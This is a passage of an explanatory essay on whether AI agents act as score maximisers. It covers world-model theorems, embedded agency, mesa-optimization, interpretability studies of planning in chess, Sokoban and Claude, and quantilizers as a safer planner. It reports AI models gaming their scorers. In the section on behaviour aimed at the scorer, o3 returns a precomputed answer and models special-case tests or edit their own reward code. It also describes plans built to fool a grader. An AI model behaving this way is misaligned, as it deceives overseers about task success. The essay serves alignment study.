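With P at 0.7 and δ at 0.1, this bound is about 0.23 for goals of depth 10 and 0.02 for goals of depth 1,000. Even for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, the bound is about 0.02 if the depth is 10,000. The bound is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, δ is 0.1 and the depth is 1,000, the bound is 0.0015, which is larger than P itself, so the agent needn't know whether the event can happen at all. For the broom, such events might include the worst accidents.

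The theorem doesn't cover agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the world's probabilities. They tested their method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The extracted probabilities were still fairly accurate on average, and they improved as the agents mastered deeper goals.

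*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half. Above that, an agent could toss a coin to decide between hopping left and right, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough, such as a choice between r successful throws in a row and s misses in a row.

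A third extension covers agents that can't fully observe the world, and it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. The agent only has to choose correctly between left and right on its first move. After that, it can wander at random and will eventually reach every state it needs. Cifuentes warns that the theorem might fail if slow success counted for less. So an agent may have the "world model" in these proofs, which contains the right probabilities, without using it to plan.

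Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy contains a model, not that the agent plans with it. They relate their result to planning, which derives a policy from a model and a goal, and to inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from a model and a policy. Their theorem derives a model from a policy and a goal. Since the goal is an input, the theorem supports the first part of the score-maximising model, the outcome predictor, but doesn't show whether a system has a fixed scoring function. An agent that will pursue any goal a user gives it satisfies the theorem just as well as one with a single permanent goal.

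### An agent inside the world it predicts

Demski and Garrabrant object to the model even as an ideal. In their example, Alexei plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his mind. Any real AI system is more like Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to change and can't hold all of it in her mind.

Emmy's model must be smaller than the world, because the world contains both her and the model. AIXI learns by ruling out hypotheses, and this method usually comes with guarantees only if one of the hypotheses is true. But a complete description of Emmy's world won't fit in her head. AIXI avoids this problem only because it is more powerful than any world it considers, so it could never be part of any of them.

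It is also unclear what Emmy's actions include. Suppose two brooms run the same program and have made the same observations. One load of water fills the cauldron, and a second floods the floor. Each broom gives a score of 1 to a full cauldron with a dry floor and 0 to any other outcome. If a broom assumes that its twin will wait, pouring scores 1. If it assumes that both will do whatever the program outputs, pouring scores 0. "The expected score given this action" therefore depends on which assumption the broom makes, and the formula doesn't specify one.

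A worse problem appears when an agent can reason about its own choice. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note, and its score is the amount of money it gets. It has access to its own source code and searches for proofs about what each choice leads to. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so leads to more money than taking the $10, and otherwise it takes the $10. This rule looks safe, since $5 is less than $10.

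Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0." Suppose P has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. The first half of P is then true, because the agent gets $5. The second half is also true, because the agent didn't take the $10, and in ordinary logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. So if P is provable, P is true.

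The agent can work through this reasoning itself. By Löb's theorem, a system of logic that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5, concluding that the $10 would have been worth nothing. Further thought doesn't help because the proof is valid, and the agent never sees evidence against its conclusion because it never takes the $10.

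Demski and Garrabrant consider several repairs. The agent could search for any proof about the value of its actions, starting with the shortest. It would then take the $10 in this simple world, but in a world harder to predict, the misleading proof may be shorter. The agent could also be less than certain about what it will do. Every action then has a probability above zero, so the expected scores are defined, but they may still be wrong. Suppose an agent almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects turning right to go badly, because turning right would mean that it was broken.

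A more promising repair is to make the agent try each action occasionally, so that it can learn the real results if similar situations come up often enough. The broom, for example, would sometimes keep pouring to see what happens.

These problems arise when a system reasons about its own code, copies of itself or the successors it might build. Many alignment arguments are about such systems, and for them "the action with the highest expected score" does not yet have an agreed definition. The problems don't affect a robot arm that predicts camera images, because its world model doesn't contain the planner. They don't undermine the simple argument about the off switch either, because that argument doesn't require the broom to reason about its own choices.

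### Does the behaviour imply the structure?

The agent structure problem is the question of whether a system that reliably achieves goals in many different situations must contain something like a predictor, a scoring function and a search. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can't answer this question, because the theorem concerns only what an agent chooses. Dovetail uses "utility maximiser" to mean an algorithm built to find the action with the highest utility, so the term describes what happens inside the agent.

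A large enough table could list the best action for every history of observations. It would behave exactly like an ideal planner but contain no search, so it is a counterexample to the simplest version of the claim. With two possible results per step, a 60-step task needs more than 10^18 entries, while a program that searches stays the same length however many steps there are. So it seems plausible that a system with limited memory must do some searching if its range of tasks is wide enough. But a compact set of rules that involve no search might also be enough, and nobody has proved how wide the range would have to be. Richens and colleagues have come closest to a proof for the predictor, and there is no comparable theorem for the other two parts.

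The answer matters for safety because a general-purpose search can use anything the predictor covers. A chess program searches extensively, but its predictor covers only the board, so it never considers distracting its opponent. Dovetail's *Agents are dangerous* gives this explanation of why agents are dangerous, but concedes that it is very unclear how the danger changes when a system has the structure only approximately.

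It also argues that an approximate agent might not stay approximate. If the agent's world model includes its own design, the agent may predict that a version closer to an ideal maximiser would achieve more of what it values, and modify itself accordingly. But this requires the agent to already have values, a search process and a detailed model of itself, so the argument can't explain how a system without those parts would acquire them. The agent would also have to predict its own future choices, which raises the same difficulties that Emmy faces.

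Other researchers look for the structure directly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that results alone can mislead, since an agent on a grid may miss its target because it has no goal or because it is following a sensible route on a wrong map. The researchers therefore decoded a map of the grid from the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, and checked whether the model's moves made sense on that map.

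*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a problem for both kinds of test. Suppose a broom always fills the cauldron with water from the well. Its goal might be a full cauldron, or a cauldron full of well water. An observer can't tell which by watching the broom until the well runs dry, and one who examines its internal states still has to decide how specifically to describe the goal before looking for it.

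## Do trained AI systems work this way?

Mickey's broom chooses actions by score because Mickey programmed it to. Developers use a score only to train a neural network, and the finished network may choose its actions in a different way. Hubinger and colleagues make this point about image classifiers. Training searches for a classifier with a low error rate, but the classifier generally doesn't search for anything when it labels a picture. They call a trained network that runs its own search a mesa-optimizer. They ask when training will produce one and what objective it will have, and call the problem of getting that objective right inner alignment.

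### What training by a score might produce

If a network contains both a search and an internal objective, it should stay competent in new situations even when it pursues the wrong goal, like the maze system that navigates skilfully to red objects. Soares's comparison with natural selection suggests that the wrong goal might be whatever correlated with a high score in training, as food and love correlated with genetic fitness. Soares also warns, in the transcript published by MIRI, that a system with a modest overall goal may contain subprocesses, such as one that manages memory, that maximise functions of their own. A safe overall goal may not help if nobody can tell what those subprocesses are doing.

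Turner (2022) questions whether reward gives a system its goal, since on his account reward only strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The computations running at that moment concern trash, cans and arm movements, so those get stronger. Later the robot may learn to predict that if it pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to press it again. If it chooses plans by how much trash ends up in the can, it has no reason to press the button, because it would then collect less trash.

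Selecting for high reward in training does not necessarily produce systems that seek reward. In the maze where every door is red, training selects just as strongly for reaching red things as for earning the reward. Theorems guarantee that some learning methods end up with the policy that maximises reward, but these theorems assume that the system keeps trying every action, and a real robot that did this would soon wreck itself.

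Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without a finished task to a finished task without reward, and he doesn't expect ordinary training to produce one. He limits the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, which excludes AIXI. In 2022 he thought a system would know nothing about rewards early in training, so there would be no computation about reward to strengthen. He has since withdrawn that step, because a language model learns about rewards from its training text before anyone starts rewarding it. He now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did, but still doesn't expect training to produce it by default.

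The accounts differ on what the robot will do if it finds the button unguarded. A mesa-optimizer will plan for its internal objective, so whether its plan includes the button depends on that objective. By Soares's analogy, the objective is probably a mixture of things that accompanied reward, such as clean floors. In Turner's account, the robot mostly keeps collecting trash. The robot may also do no search at all and have only a large stock of learned responses, like those of the cat that catches a mouse. Experiments on the insides of networks can help test this last possibility.

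### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that uses a neural network to guide a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network gives every legal move in a position a probability in one pass. Even without the search, it has a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. It might play this well by recognising patterns, or by working out what will happen after each move.

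Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where patterns would not be enough. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solves but a weaker version of it does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to the square g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, it should represent something about the rook and h4 before White moves.

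The network holds a separate list of numbers for each square of the board and updates these lists over 15 layers. Jenner and colleagues ran it on the original position and on a slightly altered one, for example with a piece added or removed. They chose alterations that changed the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied the numbers for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run and measured how far the correct move's probability fell.

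Replacing the layer 10 numbers for the square where White's *next* move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Replacing those for the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would turn 50% into about 37%.

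Information about the later move also has to reach the earlier one. In this type of network, components called attention heads carry information between squares. One head often carried it from the later move's landing square back to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set that connection, one of roughly 1.5 million in the network, to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. When Jenner and colleagues stopped these heads from tracing what a piece could do after its next move, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tried.

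They also trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the later move from the network's internal numbers. It predicted the landing square correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. A probe shows only that the network contains the information, so the interventions are stronger evidence that the network uses it.

This shows that the network predicts along one line of play in positions picked for their difficulty. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that it considers more than one line and processes positions up to seven moves ahead. How it does so varies greatly between positions.

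### Finding the best move and playing another

A network that looks ahead may still not act on what it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same chess network by switching off its later layers and reading which move it would have played at each depth. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some middle layer but not at the final one. Among puzzles chosen much as Jenner and colleagues had chosen theirs, 8,648 were "forgotten" in this way, and the network solved 23,601.

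The player sacrifices material in 87% of the forgotten solutions, and in 68% the network plays a quiet move instead. Almost half of the puzzles end in checkmate. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier interventions and found that the look-ahead was working normally. The network represented the future moves, and they still influenced its output. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, the single connection that carries information back from the later move mattered more than all the head's other connections combined.

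They suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the calculation. To test this, they estimated which change to the network's internal numbers would make it favor reducing the opponent's threats, then made the opposite change at layer 13. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let it solve 519 that it had previously missed but made it miss 129 that it had previously solved. Safe play is presumably a good habit in most games, but the winning move in a puzzle often looks reckless.

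The network has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a given position. Sandmann and colleagues fed the network the position after the correct move and the position after the move it had played. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move higher. A program that tried both moves and compared these estimates would therefore nearly always have chosen the correct one. The network makes no such comparison when it picks a move in a single pass, even though its two outputs share most of their layers.

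The training objective was not at fault either. Developers train the network to match how often the engine's tree search tries each move, and on the forgotten puzzles an average of 93.1% of those tries would have gone to the correct move. The full engine also finds these moves with enough search. The causal tests cover only one network, though Sandmann and colleagues saw forgotten puzzles in several versions of Leela. For the tested network, the model of prediction followed by argmax describes one influence on the choice of move, and learned habits can outweigh it.

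### Planning without a planner to copy

Leela's training rewarded agreement with a search, which makes its look-ahead less surprising. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network trained without a search to imitate. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid, and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. It learned from reward over 250 million moves, with no built-in search or model of the game. It does three rounds of internal computation before each move.

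Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning network would track, for every square, the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Simple probes that read the network's 32 numbers for a square predicted both directions much better than probes that read the board itself. The predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. The routes grow over successive rounds of computation, several at a time, both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network starts with a direct route that turns out to be blocked and replaces it with a longer one.

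To test whether the routes guide the network's moves, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short way and a long way to the same result. The network normally takes the short way. They added the probe's pattern for "never step here" to the squares on the short way, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long way. The table shows how often the network then solved the level the long way, compared with how often it did so when they added random patterns of similar size.

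| Layer altered | Walking the long way | Same, random pattern | Pushing a box the long way | Same, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Some of the random patterns diverted the network often and others hardly ever, but the trained patterns worked reliably for walking and fairly well for boxes. After the alteration, the probes decoded a new, longer route, so the network seems to have changed its plan and not only its next step.

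Extra time also improved the plans. When Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for five moves, the decoded routes better predicted what it did afterwards. During training, the routes became readable at about the same stage as this extra time began to help the network solve more levels.

Bush and colleagues define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by their predicted consequences, and acting on them. The evidence for evaluation is the weakest of the three, because it consists of examples in which the network drops a bad route. The probes decode routes, not scores, so the network might rate whole routes and pick the highest, or it might keep extending and repairing routes until every box has one, which would be closer to satisficing. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but say it remains open whether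 a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

Language models write text one word or part of a word at a time, but they can also prepare for words they have not yet reached. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes an example. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, internal features that stand for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, the line ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", the line ended in "green", and the words leading up to it changed to fit.

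So the model can choose the rhyme that will end a line and write the line to reach it. But that goal lasts for only one line, and it came from the poem's form. The experiment gives no reason to think that Claude has a score that persists across conversations.

### Fitting a score to a language model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for a more lasting score in *Utility Engineering*. They gave language models pairs of outcomes described in words and asked which they preferred, many times over. They then fitted a score to each outcome, treating it as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² so that the model could be undecided. The probability of choosing A over B is

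$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. If A's mean is one point higher than B's and both variances are 1, for example, the model should choose A about 76% of the time.

Such scores fitted the preferences of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and their scores for gambles were closer to the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' scores, as the formula for expected score requires. Simple probes could also predict the fitted scores from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop value systems in a meaningful sense.

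However, questions that allow only two answers will produce a ranking even from a system with no preference between them. If the model slightly favours certain wordings, the fitting procedure turns that into a difference in score. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested how stable language models' apparent cultural values are when the method of asking changes. It found that the answers varied greatly with the format of the question, and that a model's position on some issues poorly predicted its position on others.

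Mazeika and colleagues had run checks of this kind. They repeated their questions in other languages and with other wordings and option labels, and the fitted scores stayed strongly correlated. They also tested the models' choices in open-ended questions. The two papers asked about different things, so both results may hold, with some preferences surviving a change of format and others depending on it. A preference that depends on format would be of little use for predicting what the system does in new surroundings. A model may also say it prefers one outcome to another but do nothing to bring it about.

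*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) measures something closer to action, namely how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal it has been given. Suppose a model measures blocks accurately when that is its only task, but carelessly when it needs the sizes to build a tower. Its tower is then worse than its abilities allow, and the shortfall counts against its goal-directedness. The paper estimates each model's abilities from sub-tasks like these and compares the model's results on the whole task with what those abilities should have achieved.

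Most of the models did not fully use their abilities to pursue the goal they were given. The shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and urging the models to try harder made only a moderate difference. An ideal maximiser would have no shortfall, because it would use every ability that raised its expected score. The test did not measure goals the models might have had without being given them, and the models it covered are now old.

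### Consistent and random errors

If a system reliably pursues the wrong goal, its mistakes should have something in common. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much they do. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its average error in two:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 if its mistakes are all different.

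The measure is easiest to follow for a program that has to pass a single test. Suppose a pass counts as 1, a failure counts as 0, and the model's attempts pass with probability p. The average squared error is then 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The measure is the variance divided by the error, which equals p.

| Attempts that pass | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
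|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000999 | 0.999 |

On a single test, then, a nearly perfect model has the highest incoherence in the table, because its rare failures are never repeated.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In every case, incoherence was higher when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Models are less accurate on the questions that make them reason longest, but lower accuracy alone would tend to reduce measured incoherence, so it doesn't explain the result. To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues also divided repeated attempts at the same question into longer and shorter halves. The longer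 attempts were more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

The results for model size are mixed. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the trend was noisy, and consistency stayed the same or fell. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate each step of a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew. They interpret this to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it through a long sequence of steps.

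They conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They support this with the general argument that a language model traces a path through a vast space of possible states, and that among all systems that do this, those that optimise a fixed objective have measure zero.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique posted online, rejects most of this. It quotes a reply, written by the model Claude Opus 4.5, that systems that produce grammatical English also make up a zero share of all possible systems, yet training finds them. It argues that the small networks in the bowl experiment are biased because they lack ability, not because they have the wrong goal. Using an example much like the last row of the table, it also questions whether a tiny error that is almost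 all variance should reassure anyone about a very capable system. In a reply on the same page, someone from the paper's side agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment.

Two other posts criticize the inference from the data. According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, the experiments are also consistent with other conclusions. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main observation but argues that the measure lumps together failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

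The measure has a more basic limit as a test for internal goals, because it compares answers with a target that the experimenters chose. A system can pursue a goal of its own in a different way each time. For example, a broom whose goal is to flood the workshop might overfill the cauldron on Monday and break a pipe on Tuesday, so it would look erratic if judged by the position of its buckets. A broom that always turns left because its hinge is jammed would look perfectly consistent, even though it has no goal.

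Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that bias can come from a gap between the system's behaviour and its training objective, or from a gap between that objective and what the developers meant. They believe the second gap was small in their tasks, which had clear right answers. Where the training objective is badly specified, they worry that this gap would come to cause most of the error as systems improve and the other errors shrink towards zero. More capable models would then fail *more* consistently, by doing what the training objective rewards.

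The safest finding is that small random errors add up over a long task unless something corrects them. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging works for science questions, but it can't reverse an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

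### Behaviour aimed at the scorer

When developers do specify the objective badly, models often get a high score in a way the developers didn't intend, which is usually called *reward hacking*. For instance, a programming model might write code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured this in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 did it in 30.4% of runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in 0.7% of runs on a broader set of software tasks. In the research tasks, the model could usually see how the scoring worked. In one case, o3 was asked to make a program faster, but it found the correct answer that the scorer had already computed and returned that instead.

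A rate like this depends on the judgement of whoever reads the runs. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by ignoring them. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version of these tasks. Neither figure estimates how often models cheat in ordinary use, because both sets of tasks made cheating unusually easy or tempting. Similar behaviour has continued in newer systems. METR reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed mainly motivated to understand how the scorer worked.

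A model that special-cases the tests may be applying argmax to the wrong score. The network may represent the scorer, predict the score each action would get and choose the highest. Or it may have learned a habit. If special-casing the tests earned rewards during training, training strengthened the computations that do it, and the model now does it whenever a task looks similar, without predicting any score. Turner stresses that "reward hacking" covers both cases. He would say that a system pursues reward only if it goes after the signal itself, for example by overwriting the number in memory, and he thinks that almost everything observed so far consists of finding unintended solutions to tasks.

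Some evidence supports his view. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained models on a series of tasks in which they could earn rewards by increasingly serious kinds of gaming, then gave them access to a copy of the code that computed their own reward. The models changed that code in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. They had not been trained on that step, so the result shows that gaming can spread to new cases. But such a low rate is hard to reconcile with a search for the highest reward, since the models could have changed the code in every trial.

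A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. Turner points out that a sentence about needing "higher reward" might be loose talk about doing well, a phrase copied from texts about AI, or a sign that the model believes reward will help with some other goal. When METR asked o3 whether its cheating was what the user had wanted, o3 said no in all ten attempts. This shows that the model could predict the user's wishes and still act differently, as the broom can predict Mickey's horror and carry on, but not what the model was using to choose its actions.

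Changing the scorer would distinguish the explanations more clearly. Suppose a model has learned to special-case visible tests, and the developers then announce that a person will read the code and tests will no longer count. A model that chooses by predicted score should immediately stop special-casing and write code that impresses the reader, whether or not it works, whereas a model with a habit should keep special-casing until further training weakens the habit. Some models investigate an unfamiliar scorer before doing anything else. This behavior fits choosing by predicted score better than a fixed trick does, but it could itself be a habit that training rewarded. Turner's stricter test requires that a model, after ordinary training, choose a higher reward signal over a finished task more than 70% of the time in many different settings, and interfere with the signal to get it.

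## Can an AI plan well without maximising a score?

Even if training doesn't produce score-maximisers, designers could build them deliberately, and many alignment proposals assume that they will. Alex Turner argued in two 2022 essays, the first written with Garrett Baker, that maximising a score is a bad design. Other researchers have proposed planners that keep the outcome predictor but don't simply return the option with the highest expected score.

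### Plans that fool the grader

In the proposals Turner criticises, an actor suggests plans and a *grader*, which may be a person or a program, rates them. Suppose designers who want diamonds build a grader that estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce, then train the actor to find the plans with the highest ratings. If the training succeeds, the actor aims for high ratings rather than diamonds. Some possible plan would probably get an enormous rating but produce no diamonds, and the actor is searching for that plan. Turner calls this grader optimization. The actor doesn't need to tamper with anything, because the grader can be a formula inside its own planner, and it only has to find a plan that the formula overrates.

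Turner imagines a mother who can choose what her child will care about. *Value-child* cares about working hard and behaving well. *Evaluation-child* cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well, which he predicts using a mental model of her. At first both children do their schoolwork. Then evaluation-child finds that his model gives slightly better ratings to plans that keep him near the gym teacher, whom his mother has a crush on, so he works a little less and spends more time near the gym. Once he is much smarter, he discovers that writing certain symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head makes the model give a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child has no reason to write the symbols, because doing so involves no hard work.

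Scoring errors do more harm when the system compares more plans. Turner says he usually considers at most three, so a passing mood that distorts his view of one of them does little harm. If plans are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the optimizer's curse (the average overestimate of the chosen plan's score) grows from 0.85 standard deviations with three plans to more than 9 with 10^20. Real graders may overestimate by more, since their errors about strange plans can be far larger than normally distributed errors would be.

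Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident that nobody will train one that can do so even if it is somewhat smarter than the actor. He exempted trivial cases, such as a grader that gives 1 to a single plan the designers wrote out and 0 to everything else. His claim concerned plans that people could not have specified themselves.

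### Where the few plans come from

Paul Christiano replied that avoiding such systems would be enough only if planning turned out not to be useful, or if people could be persuaded not to build planners. Otherwise, someone has to find a way to get the benefits of planning without the danger. Turner answered that he doesn't object to planning, and that value-child plans all the time. In the same discussion, Wei Dai worried that a maximising system would beat one that doesn't maximise in a fair competition. Turner thinks the reverse, because a system that considers every plan must also spend effort protecting its own judgement from the worst of them.

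Rohin Shah disputed that choosing among two or three plans is safer in itself. If the plans are good enough to achieve something difficult, some process has already selected them strongly, and their safety depends on what it selected for. Value-child is safe only if his mother gave him the right values. She might instead have raised a child who values doing hard things and enrols in ever harder courses while his grades fall. Designers could make the same kind of mistake by rewarding a system for a plan that produced pictures of diamonds, which they mistook for real ones.

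Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect to work. People don't have to love their mothers perfectly to love them, and a small change in a value usually changes a few decisions slightly. A grader with one bad flaw, however, fails completely if a search over all plans finds it. But in Shah's examples the system values the wrong thing, rather than valuing the right thing slightly too weakly. A system that values pretty, transparent rocks will pursue them with all its planning ability, and may fill the universe with quartz.

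Alignment researcher Steven Byrnes thought that value-child only hides the conflict. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds and builds a system that also wants diamonds, but its concept of a diamond differs from his. The system may find a clever plan for making things that only it would call diamonds. It wouldn't see this as fooling anyone, but for the programmer the result would be as disastrous as if it had fooled a grader. After discussing this with Byrnes, Turner blamed much of the disagreement on his own unclear writing. He explained that he objects to systems whose main goal is a high rating, not to every system that uses ratings.

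The distinction between the children seems to matter when a system can reflect on its own mistakes. Value-child, unlike evaluation-child, has a reason to check whether a plan looks wonderful only because it has confused him. But if value-child compared trillions of plans by how much hard work he predicted from each, he would also tend to pick one he had overestimated. He is safer partly because he searches less, and Dai doubted that a very capable system could keep its search so small. People consider few plans and still fall for cults and strange ideologies, and a system as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does.

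### Choosing at random among the better plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a planner called a *quantilizer*. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a careful person, would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps a fixed top share q of the base distribution, and draws one action at random from that share. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's 2016 workshop paper, describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximiser.

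Write γ(a) for the base probability of action a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. Keeping only a share q of the distribution multiplies the probabilities of the remaining actions by 1/q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Let c(a) be the harm an action does, which may be unknown but is never negative. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c]$$

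If a person choosing an action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. This limit holds even if nobody has written the catastrophe into the scoring function or thought of it.

Suppose the broom's base distribution comes from a sensible apprentice, who does nothing 10% of the time, pours one load 60% of the time, tops up 29.99% of the time and pours without stopping 0.01% of the time. The table uses the original scores, which leave out floods.

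| q | Chance of pouring without stopping | Average expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.01% | 0.867 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.990 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.990 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 0.999 |

In this example, mild selection gives nearly all the benefit. Making q smaller adds almost nothing to the score until q is so small that the broom floods the workshop every time.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, since choosing the best of 100 draws makes no action more than 100 times as likely. But it selects slightly less well for the same risk, averaging about the 99th percentile of the base distribution, while a quantilizer with q at 0.01 averages the 99.5th. A designer can approximate a quantilizer by drawing many samples and picking at random from the top fraction q. A faster computer can draw more samples, which makes the approximation more accurate without increasing selection strength,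 because q stays fixed.

Taylor proved that if the designers know nothing about the harm except its average under the base distribution, no other rule with the same limit on expected harm achieves a higher expected score. If a rule makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, all the harm could come from that action, and expected harm would then exceed the limit. A penalty on KL divergence doesn't prevent this. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, a system raised the probability of a wildly overrated answer from 10^−18 to 10^−4 with very little divergence. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 could raise it to 10^−16 at most.

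The guarantee protects people only if the base distribution already makes dangerous actions rare, which is why Taylor suggests basing it on what humans would do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* shows that counting arguments about power-seeking apply to quantilizers that instead give every option the same base probability, as well as to maximisers and rules that take the best of k random options.

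This also limits how much a quantilizer can achieve. With q at 0.01, it acts roughly like a person on their best attempt in a hundred, as judged by the scoring function. If only one human attempt in a trillion would solve a problem, q has to be about 10^−12 to make success likely. The bound then multiplies a one-in-a-million risk by a trillion, so it no longer guarantees any safety.

Repeated choices also weaken the protection. Suppose a disaster requires four unusual actions in a row, and a person has a one in 1,000 chance of taking each. The person would cause the disaster once in 10^12 attempts. A quantilizer that chooses each action separately, with q at 0.01, may have a one in ten chance of taking each, and so cause the disaster once in 10,000 attempts. Quantilizing over whole policies would restore the original bound, but usually far too many policies exist to rank. MIRI also reports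 that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected scores.

MIRI suggests that a quantilizer is less likely than a satisficer to build a maximiser. A satisficer only needs a good enough result, and it might build a maximiser because a maximiser would certainly achieve one. A quantilizer is unlikely to do so if its base distribution gives a very low probability to handing the task to a maximiser.

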